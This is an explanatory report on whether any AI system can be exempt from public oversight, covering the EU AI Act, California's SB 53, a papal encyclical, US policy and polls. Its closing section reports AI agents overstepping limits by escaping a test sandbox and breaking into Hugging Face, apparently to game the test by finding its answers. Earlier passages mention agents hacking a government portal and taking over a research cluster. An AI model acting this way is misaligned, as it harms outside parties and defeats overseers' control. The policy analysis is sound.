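# Public Oversight of AI: Whether Any System Can Be Exempt, and How Oversight Can Scale with Capability and Impact

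## What is public oversight of AI, and who says no system may be exempt?

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of bodies answerable to the public to learn about an AI system, test it, restrict it and penalise those responsible for it. These bodies are mostly regulators and courts, but sometimes ministries or public testing institutes. Since 2021, European lawmakers have argued about which AI systems these powers should cover, and several American states have passed their own laws. One position is that no system should be exempt from public oversight, however powerful it is and whoever owns it. This leaves open how much oversight each system should get, since software that sorts holiday photographs hardly needs the same treatment as a model that can break into computer networks.

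Medicines regulators have all the powers in the definition. A company that wants to sell a drug must give the regulator its trial data (the power to know). Inspectors can enter the factory and take samples (the power to test). The regulator can refuse a licence or order a drug off the shelves (the power to stop), and a company that hid side effects can face fines or prosecution (the power to penalise). Each power is weak without the others. A regulator that can fine a company but cannot read its files will depend on outside reports to learn of most faults. If it can read the files but cannot halt a sale, it can do little more than publish its concerns.

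The regulator is public because it answers to elected politicians, who set its mandate and budget, and to the courts, where a company or patient can challenge a decision they think is unlawful.

Several other arrangements are called oversight but lack these features. One is human oversight, a person's ability to monitor and override a system in use. A recruiter, for example, may be able to set aside a program's ranking of job applicants. The recruiter's role is like that of a nurse who watches a patient and stops the drip when something goes wrong, while public oversight is like the work of a medicines regulator. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), a paper on the difference between oversight and control, cites a warning by the scholar Koulu that a "human in the loop" can become an "empty procedural shell". It also criticizes EU law for leaving standards bodies to work out what meaningful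 human oversight requires. Either kind of oversight can exist without the other, since a recruiter may check every ranking in a firm that no authority can inspect, and an authority may license a machine that nobody monitors while it runs.

Company self-governance corresponds to the drug maker's own quality department. *Can the Pope's Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance?* (Dobrygowski, 2026) defines technology governance as guardrails on decisions, whether they are in a law or an organisation's own protocols. This definition is broader than public oversight because it includes protocols that a company can rewrite at will. Private audit falls between self-governance and public oversight. An outside firm may examine a developer's claims more thoroughly than any civil servant would, but in a voluntary audit the developer chooses the auditor, pays for the work and decides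 what to do about the findings. An audit becomes part of public oversight when a law requires it and an authority can act on the results.

### Models, systems and the points where an authority can step in

An AI model is the trained core of a product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn an input into an output. A system is what a company builds around a model, with an interface, instructions and connections to other software. One model can sit inside thousands of systems. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says general-purpose models are regulated partly because they can perform many tasks and so form the basis for a range of "downstream" systems.

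Training is the process that sets a model's weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in that process, which lawmakers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. After training, a developer can release the model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send requests to the model, which it can still change or switch off. Or it can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

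A developer may also use a model inside the company, for instance to write software, before releasing it to the public or without ever releasing it. A law whose duties begin when a model is sold does not cover this internal use.

Most laws apply duties to an AI system or company only if it meets a trigger, which is a measurable fact such as training compute, tested capability, type of use, number of users or revenue. Systems or companies that meet the same trigger and have the same duties form a tier.

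### A pope and a coalition

Pope Leo XIV addressed public oversight of AI in an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII wrote about the industrial revolution. Leo XIV warns in paragraph 95 that concentrated digital power tends to "evade public oversight", and in paragraphs 105 to 108 he answers with accountability, law and independent oversight.

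The University of Asia and the Pacific's *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* give some of the detail. Leo wants responsibility to run through every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for concrete decisions. He does not think it enough to "align" machines with human values, the usual term for training them to behave as people would wish. The ethical framework behind the training must itself be open to public discussion and subject to shared standards of social justice. And he asks for clear criteria and effective oversight above all where AI touches public goods and fundamental rights, so the idea that oversight should grow with a system's effect on people is already there. (In October 2026 he followed this with a call for international institutions.)

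How much of this is a demand for law is open to interpretation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, suggests that the encyclical could be read as an updated statement of corporate social responsibility, a tradition that rests largely on principles companies adopt for themselves. But he also quotes a passage in which Leo wants "the use of data and technology" under public oversight so that profit is not the only guide, and a company cannot provide public oversight of itself, however good its principles. In DT Next's *The story of Pope Leo's ‘landmark’ text on AI technology*, a member of the panel that presented the encyclical takes a more political view, describing a call to move decisions about technology out of private boardrooms and into a public space of transparency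 and shared power. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the same panel. Some observers welcomed his presence, while others took it as a sign that the industry was capturing the Vatican.

An encyclical does not bind governments, so its weight depends on its reasons and the standing of the Church. Hurley (2026), in *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures*, thinks it fair to ask whether an institution with such failures is well placed to advise on regulation, and replies that a close reading shows Leo understands them. The objection weakens the Church's standing as an adviser without weakening the principle of public oversight. It arguably supports that principle, since the Church's failure to police itself shows why outsiders should be able to inspect an institution.

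The other prominent statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is secular in form, though churches were involved. A coalition of faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures, progressive organisations and AI researchers issued its 33 principles on 4 March 2026. The coalition wrote the Declaration over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. Backers include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Declaration's website now shows 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations.

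Under the heading "No Corporate Welfare", the signatories reject government bailouts and say that AI corporations "should not be exempted from regulatory oversight". In a separate principle, they call for highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" to be reviewed before development starts, by a body with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override, not industry self-regulation". They want chatbots, "like drugs", to be tested later, before deployment, for harms such as increased suicidal thinking. They also call for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. The list has separate entries for human control of AI and independent oversight, so the drafters evidently saw a person with an override button and an authority with legal powers as different safeguards.

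In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters that accompanies the text, 80% chose "humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits", and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Because the first answer combines several things that people like, the poll is better evidence of a general mood than of support for a rule without exceptions.

The claim that *no system* may be exempt goes further than either passage and needs its own arguments. Leo describes a tendency of concentrated power. The Declaration's sentence is about AI corporations, which leaves out a model that a ministry builds for itself or one that a private person runs from downloaded weights.

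### The European dispute over general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, would in effect have exempted the makers of the most versatile models from its documentation requirements, though no clause explicitly exempted them. The proposal tied the main duties to high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit. A general-purpose model, one that can serve many ends, has no fixed use, so it did not count as high-risk. A developer would have had to meet these duties only if it substantially modified or adapted the system for a high-risk use.

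Industry wanted to keep general-purpose AI out of the AI Act. BSA, a trade association of software companies, argued in September 2022 that including it "would directly counter the main objective of the AI Act", which was to put the minimum necessary requirements on well-defined risky situations. The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, nevertheless moved towards some duties for the original developers. It left the details to the Commission and exempted developers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. By March 2023, the proposals described in *General Purpose AI* (Muller, 2023) ranged from leaving such systems out of the Act altogether to giving them their own status.

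In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) opposed any exemption in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*. They argued that some faults in a base model persist in whatever customers build on it. Models had produced hate speech, and had memorised and repeated phone numbers and medical documents. A small firm that adapts a model usually cannot see the training data, whereas the developer can, and often has far more money to spend on checks. If the law covers only the final application, the developer profits from it while someone else is held responsible. They thought a developer's disclaimer would become an escape clause, like the privacy notices that nobody reads. They also wanted a definition broad enough to cover more than chatbots, and warned that narrow benchmark tests could reduce scrutiny to box-ticking. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 institutional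 and individual signatories.

The argument is strong for defects that pass from a model to everything built on it, but weaker for harms caused when an employer misuses a sound model. Gebru and colleagues accept that firms applying a model should be accountable for the context in which they use it.

The exemption nearly came back in a different form in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct without initial sanctions for foundation models, another name for much the same class (Euractiv, 2023). In a joint paper quoted by TechInformed, they argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology". They wanted developers to publish technical information about their models and, according to Agence Europe, a European body to draw up guidelines. Under that plan, an authority would have learned something about each model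 but would have had little power to impose penalties at first.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) instead regulates the models themselves, through binding duties on their providers that have applied since 2 August 2025. Its fifth chapter covers all providers of general-purpose models. The list of annexes from EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, shows that the Act requires technical documentation on the model and separate information for the firms that build on it, which addresses one of the researchers' main complaints. Providers of systemic-risk models, those with capabilities that match the most advanced models, must also test their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Codes of practice still have a role, though a smaller one.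 According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant articles, a provider of a systemic-risk model may use an approved code to demonstrate compliance, and one that follows neither a code nor a European standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

The Act did not include everything the researchers wanted. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of the lead authors, had wanted all general-purpose models to count as high-risk, but the Act reserves its heavier model duties for those classed as posing systemic risk.

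### Within reach, and under heavy duties

The Act's two levels illustrate a distinction that people often confuse, between whether a public authority has any power over a system and how heavy that system's duties are. A model below 10^25 FLOP normally carries light duties, but the Commission can still designate it as a systemic-risk model on other grounds, using criteria in an annex to the Act. Someone can therefore insist that no system be exempt and still want most AI software to face no paperwork. A law can also impose heavy duties on a few well-known products while giving authorities no power over a more dangerous system. Opponents of "regulating everything" are often objecting to heavy duties, while supporters of "no exemptions" may only be asking that authorities have power over every system.

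A system can be exempt from oversight in law or in practice. A legal exemption is a rule that places a system or activity outside an oversight law. It may be explicit, or it may follow from a definition, as in the Commission's 2021 draft. Under the Council's disclaimer, a company could have written its own exemption. A practical exemption exists when the law covers a system but no authority can see it, understand it or stop it. The regulator may not know that a model exists because the company uses it only internally. It may have all the documents but employ nobody who can judge them, or it may order a halt after the weights have spread to thousands of private computers.

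A parliament can end a legal exemption by amending a statute, but a system can still be exempt in practice even when the statute covers every system. To end a practical exemption, the oversight authority needs access to the models, staff with the skill to test them, and a responsible person or company within its jurisdiction.

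## Is there a good argument for allowing no exemptions?

Legal power over other people's work is an intrusion, so anyone who wants public authorities to have it over every AI system should justify it. Supporters of allowing no exemptions give three reasons, which concern the power AI gives its owners, the risks those owners impose on outsiders, and the way companies respond to gaps in the law, but none supports imposing equal duties on all systems.

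### Power that people cannot check

The philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor, in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), told a US Senate committee that ungoverned social and political power is "deeply incompatible with democratic principles". Her argument has roughly this shape:

1. In a democracy, nobody may justifiably hold power over other people's basic liberties and opportunities unless those people have a say in it and can call its holder to account.
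2. Some AI systems give their owners such power, or add to power they already had.
3. Professional standards, good intentions and market pressure do not make that power answerable by themselves.
4. Public authorities should therefore have power over those systems.

The claim about standards and markets is the easiest to dispute. Vallor counts shared norms, technical standards and market incentives among the ways a democracy governs, and thinks most significant powers need a combination of tools. Someone could accept her principle and still hold that competition and good engineering standards are enough for AI. She counters that several AI companies cut or abolished their ethics and safety teams in 2022 and 2023, just as generative tools were reaching the public. The cuts show how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary safeguard, but not that harm followed in each case.

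The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a deeper reason to distrust voluntary restraint. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another when he can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness could end tomorrow. An applicant whose loan depends on a scoring model she cannot see or contest is in a milder version of the same position, even if her score is fair. So on Pettit's account, a company's good behavior so far does not justify exempting it from oversight. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little freedom. Even on their view, someone other than the company has to assess that likelihood, because the company's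 word is poor evidence.

Vallor limits her argument to AI that affects basic liberties and opportunities. She says many uses do not, so it makes no sense to talk about a need to govern AI as a whole. Her argument therefore justifies authority over powerful systems, with duties that grow with their power. But somebody has to decide which systems are powerful. If the owners decide, they can exempt themselves, so an authority needs at least the right to ask about any system, even though it will never have reason to ask about many of them.

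### Risk that nobody agreed to

The second argument is about bystanders:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk unless they agree to it or a fair procedure decides on their behalf.
2. Some AI systems expose people who neither use them nor profit from them.
3. A developer cannot ask everyone at risk, so a public decision has to stand in for their consent.
4. Public authorities should therefore have power over systems that carry serious risk to others.

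Vallor's example is Cruise, a company that tested driverless taxis on public roads in California. After one of the cars dragged a pedestrian, who had not agreed to be part of the test, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the service, apparently because Cruise had concealed safety issues and evidence. More recently, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into websites including an Australian government portal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), and the people who relied on those sites had no say either.

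A consent requirement, taken literally, would forbid almost everything. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and no city could function if each pedestrian had a veto. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, has proposed a more workable test, which allows exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to her advantage. Driving roughly passes, since most pedestrians also benefit from vehicles and the law makes drivers carry insurance. Whether AI passes depends on who benefits and who compensates the injured. A developer is badly placed to judge this because it keeps much of the profit and bears little of the harm.

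Delay can also lead to deaths if AI would have found a medicine sooner. That is a good reason for an authority to weigh benefits as well as dangers, but a weaker reason to let the developer weigh them alone.

A harder objection to answer is that the public has already consented by electing governments that chose light rules. A legislature may decide that a risk is worth taking, but it should keep the means to discover that it was wrong, and an exemption gives up those means. This argument against exemptions therefore allows an authority to impose no duties on a system, as long as it can review that decision when the facts change. Like the argument from power, it ties the duties to what is at stake, so a spam filter whose worst failure is a lost message does not need a safety inspection.

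### Where the riskiest work goes

The third argument predicts how companies will behave:

1. Oversight duties cost time and money, and usually cost most for the riskiest work.
2. Companies move work to where the duties are lightest, if moving is cheap.
3. An exempt category will therefore come to hold more dangerous work than it did when lawmakers defined it.

Vallor makes the second point in one line of her testimony, saying that multinational corporations will exploit regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business to fall under the easiest rules. For example, American fuel-economy rules long held light trucks to a looser standard than cars, and Chrysler designed its PT Cruiser to count as a truck, though most buyers saw it as a small family car. For AI, the prediction rests more on analogies like this than on measured cases.

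The case for allowing no exemptions also depends heavily on how a developer gets into the exempt category. Hardly any company would shrink its revenue to qualify as small. An exemption for internal use is much easier to qualify for, since the developer only has to postpone the release and keep working. Vallor expects most technology companies to comply with reasonable, well-enforced rules, and if she is right, developers will move into exempt categories more slowly than a cynic would predict. Lawmakers can then tolerate exemptions that are hard to qualify for and watch the others closely.

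This is the only one of the three arguments that counts against exemptions as such, because a category that is harmless today may fill up with dangerous work later. Even so, it supports only a thin kind of universal authority: the right to learn what is going on in every category, and to add duties if the work there becomes dangerous. (Any sharp jump in duties between tiers creates some of the same temptation.)

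### Delay, China and the American administration's case

The most common objection is that oversight delays the benefits of AI. AI spreads expertise and lets a small firm do work that once required a large one, and premature rules could forfeit these gains and cede strategic ground to China, as AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarises the opponents' position. Approval before release would be the most burdensome requirement. Developers now replace their models every few months, so a six-month review could take up most of a model's commercial life. The process would also be harder on a start-up with no legal department than on a company with hundreds of lawyers.

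The Trump administration has built its policy on this objection. In December 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries and that its AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He objected mostly to state laws, arguing that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws interfere with commerce beyond the state's borders. He claimed that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results, and he wanted officials to identify state laws that compel developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and states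 with "onerous" ones could lose some broadband funding.

Trump has held to this position under pressure. In September 2026 he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Later that month he and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on internal and external reviews. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form, but added that "we have to watch it".

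The administration still wants to keep power over AI companies while avoiding binding duties written by Congress or the states. The order asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of Trump's AI task force, promised in November to publish all the laws that already apply to AI labs (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). He warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry. He also vowed to use tools such as export controls against labs that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

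That arrangement has drawbacks for the companies too. By June 2026, the administration's shifting plans for vetting models had some in the industry wishing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A company can plan around a published rule, even a strict one, far more easily than around an official's changing preferences. The order's legality is also disputed. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Rubenstein (2026) goes further in *The Myth of Inevitability*, arguing that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

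The innovation objection is strong against heavy duties but weak against oversight authority itself, since an unused power to inspect delays nobody. Even Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues for light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns rather than no regulation. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a group of former heads of government and scientists reject as misleading the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety, but they don't say much about why. Vallor gives a better reply. She says that good governance lowers the risk for those who invest in AI or adopt it, and that public backlash has held back other technologies, including genetically modified crops and nuclear power. The nuclear example can also support the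 objection, though, since reactors have had strict regulators for decades and the industry blames those regulators for much of its costs.

### Secrets and skill

An overseer needs to see information that developers have good reason to keep secret, such as security arrangements or test results that could serve as instructions for an attack. Every office that keeps a copy gives thieves another target, and governments have a poor record of protecting sensitive data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management admitted that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. If a regulator held a frontier model's weights and a foreign state stole them, oversight would have led to a harm it is meant to prevent.

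Inspectors can partly address the secrecy objection by testing a model on the developer's premises and taking away only their findings. An authority can also hold information without publishing it, as medicines regulators do with trade secrets. The secrets may already be unsafe with the companies. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strict rules, says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it more access to frontier models than the US government has. He gives no evidence. If he is even partly right, keeping the authorities out does little to protect the secrets, and an authority with power over the companies could order them to improve their security. The objection is still a good reason to limit what officials copy and publish.

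Lack of skill is harder to deal with, because an incompetent authority can do harm. It may approve a dangerous model, which the public then trusts because of the approval, or it may rely on the judgment of the company's own engineers. Vallor asks who would suggest, after the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, that the company should have been regulated less. But Boeing was already regulated by the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and its staff did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in both crashes, so that software was close to exempt in practice.

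The usual reply is that agencies develop expertise once they are given responsibility, since an agency with no powers has little reason to hire experts and little to offer them. Authorities can also bring in outsiders. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Outsiders may prove poor at assessing the most capable systems, in which case an authority should be slow to certify anything as safe. Exempting the systems would not make them any better understood, and it would take oversight away from one of the few bodies with a reason to learn how they work.

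### Censorship and the power of the state

David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, fears the government more than the AI companies. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicts a federal department that would have to approve every frontier model before release. Its regulators would "give their notes" on each model and hold it back until the developer addressed their concerns about disinformation and dissenting opinion.

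It is a prediction about his political opponents, but part of it describes real proposals. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November 2026, campaigned for an agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order a shutdown. Many people now get information from chatbots, so an official who could delay a model until its answers changed would have something like the power of the officials who once licensed printing. The official could get those changes without banning anything, because a company waiting for approval has a strong reason to do what he suggests.

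Supporters of oversight can answer part of Sacks's objection by drafting the law carefully. A statute can limit the grounds for blocking a model to dangers such as weapons or break-ins, and forbid officials to judge the opinions in its output. In the bipartisan talks that Senate leaders began before the election, negotiators planned to let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Pettit's theory requires similar safeguards, since he holds that a state also dominates its citizens when they cannot control how it uses its power. But these safeguards do not stop informal pressure. The objection is therefore a serious argument against licensing every model, but a much weaker one against a right to inspect.

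An exemption from AI law would not give companies the protection he wants, because officials have other powers. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used a national-security directive against Anthropic. Anyone who fears a surveillance state should also want public oversight to cover the government's own AI systems, since those are the most likely to be used for surveillance and the ones governments are most tempted to exempt.

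### Resilience instead of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether models are the right thing to control. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They also think harm usually depends on context the model lacks. For example, a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. They think the better defences are downstream of the model, in email filters, secure browsers and quick software fixes.

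They especially criticize attempts to restrict who may build or hold powerful models, arguing that such limits would be hard to enforce and would leave the technology in a few hands, so that one company's failure could hurt everyone. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, together with rules on particular uses.

Much of this is compatible with a rule against exemptions. Narayanan and Kapoor favour reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Mandatory reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers both require an authority with some power over developers. Aircraft and medicines are also normal technologies, and regulators have authority over their makers as well as their users. The dispute is about how heavy the duties on developers should be, and whether the law should restrict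 open-weight models at all.

Rules on use also do not cover harm that occurs before there is any use to regulate. Wiblin mentions a hack in which a swarm of AI agents took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, and complains that the public still does not have the full story. A rule on hiring or credit could not apply in a case like that, because no employer or bank is involved. Resilience would help the victims of an attack that spread outside the company, but only an authority with power over the developer could find out how the attack started.

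### What polls can and cannot settle

Supporters of strict oversight often cite public opinion. The survey that accompanies the Pro-Human AI Declaration, Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), comes from a group that campaigns for such rules, so it helps to compare it with others. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes the sample of another survey, commissioned by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* presents a Gallup survey made with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covers the power to stop a system.

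| Survey | Sample (US) | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely voters, online, 19–20 February 2026, ±4.7 points | Humans in charge, privacy, protected children and accountable companies, or fast progress without heavy rules, where markets decide what works | 80% to 10% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adult citizens, mostly online, 17 February–20 March 2026, ±3.5 points | Whether government has done too little, too much or about enough to regulate AI | 65% too little, 8% too much, 26% about right |
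| Verasight | 1,690 adults, July 2026, ±2.8 points | Federal authority to block a risky system | 80% in favour |
| Labow | 2,140 adults, online and by telephone, 24–28 September 2026, ±2.9 points | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative sample of adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |

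The Declaration's question is the least informative because it combines several popular aims in one answer. Annenberg offered a middle answer and still found a clear majority for more regulation. Gallup's question is better still because it mentioned a tradeoff. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. That result partly reflects a wish for human oversight rather than public oversight.

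Respondents are much less sure who should oversee AI. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, and only 48% wanted the government to. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry. In a Fox News poll, men and older voters were more inclined to put Congress in control of AI development, while women and younger voters preferred the tech industry to monitor its own AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

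Even the support of a large majority could not settle the argument. Voters can want a rule and be wrong about how dangerous a model is or how much would be lost through a delay. Pettit is also concerned with everyone under another's power, including people the majority would be willing to ignore. And people who support blocking risky systems could still favor exempting all the others.

The polls do weaken the claim that Americans have consented to the current light rules. The November 2026 elections weaken it a little further, since they gave Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats and a large majority in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Trump can veto a binding law, and Congress would then need 67 votes in the Senate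 and 290 in the House to override him. Wiblin expects that to be very hard at today's level of concern.

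## Which AI systems escape public oversight today?

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of AI models, so the written exemptions that matter most are in the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Most of the exemptions have a sensible purpose, such as protecting university research or military secrets. They differ in how much dangerous work they cover and in whether another authority still has power over that work.

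### Research and internal use

Two paragraphs of the AI Act exempt research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a short public guide to the Act, also mentions prototyping. Product law usually works this way. Regulators check the products that companies sell rather than their prototypes, and universities do not have to file paperwork on every failed experiment.

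This exemption is limited for the largest models. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The Commission can therefore ask how a developer tested a model it later sold, but it has a weaker basis for asking about a model the developer keeps for itself.

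It is unclear whether the Act covers internal use at all. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, reads the Act as covering internal use unless the system serves only scientific purposes. On his reading, it does not cover development and testing before any internal use. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use there. The Act therefore seems to cover a company that runs its new system in a Dublin office, even if no customer ever sees it.

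This reading could fail in two ways. First, the definition refers to AI systems, whereas the heaviest duties are on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates once a provider places them on the market. (Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excuses some purely internal uses from the model duties, but not when the model poses systemic risk.) Second, the research exemption might cover the most worrying case, in which AI companies use their best models to design and train the next ones. Companies increasingly do this, and some researchers fear it could produce systems nobody can check. A company might call this work scientific research. The word "sole" in the exemption counts against that, since the same model usually also writes ordinary software or helps the legal department, but the point is unsettled.

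Internal use can last a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Pistillo.

California's SB 53 explicitly covers companies' internal use of their AI models. The text, copied in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company handles the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another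 reasonable schedule of its choosing.

These duties are light. The developer writes its own framework and decides how thorough an assessment should be. The office receives summaries, which the public cannot obtain under the state's records law, and SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a lab. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and sharing the model with an outside evaluator does not count.

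The revenue test leaves another gap, because the internal-use duties apply only to developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing may have hardly any revenue, so it could train a frontier model with investors' money and use it only in-house without sending the state any summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, as every frontier developer must. This exemption is close to the worst kind discussed earlier, since the developer gets it by holding back a product.

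### Harm during testing

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of AI agents' hacking ability harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. The agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the attack to 11 July and calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of its kind.

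Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement and advises users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers on 21 July, ten days after the attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

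According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face first described the damage as access to a limited set of internal datasets and to service credentials, then added findings about customers' content on 27 July. In late July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened (Fortune, 2026).

It is doubtful that OpenAI had to tell any American authority. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable "critical safety incident" in identical terms. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to a catastrophe, and nobody is known to have suffered any injury. The other category has several conditions:

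1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The way it does so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or simply used every means they had. The condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's exclusion is narrower than that. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy, since a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than mass injury. Arnold and Llerena's answer to whether these laws required a report is "arguably 'no'".

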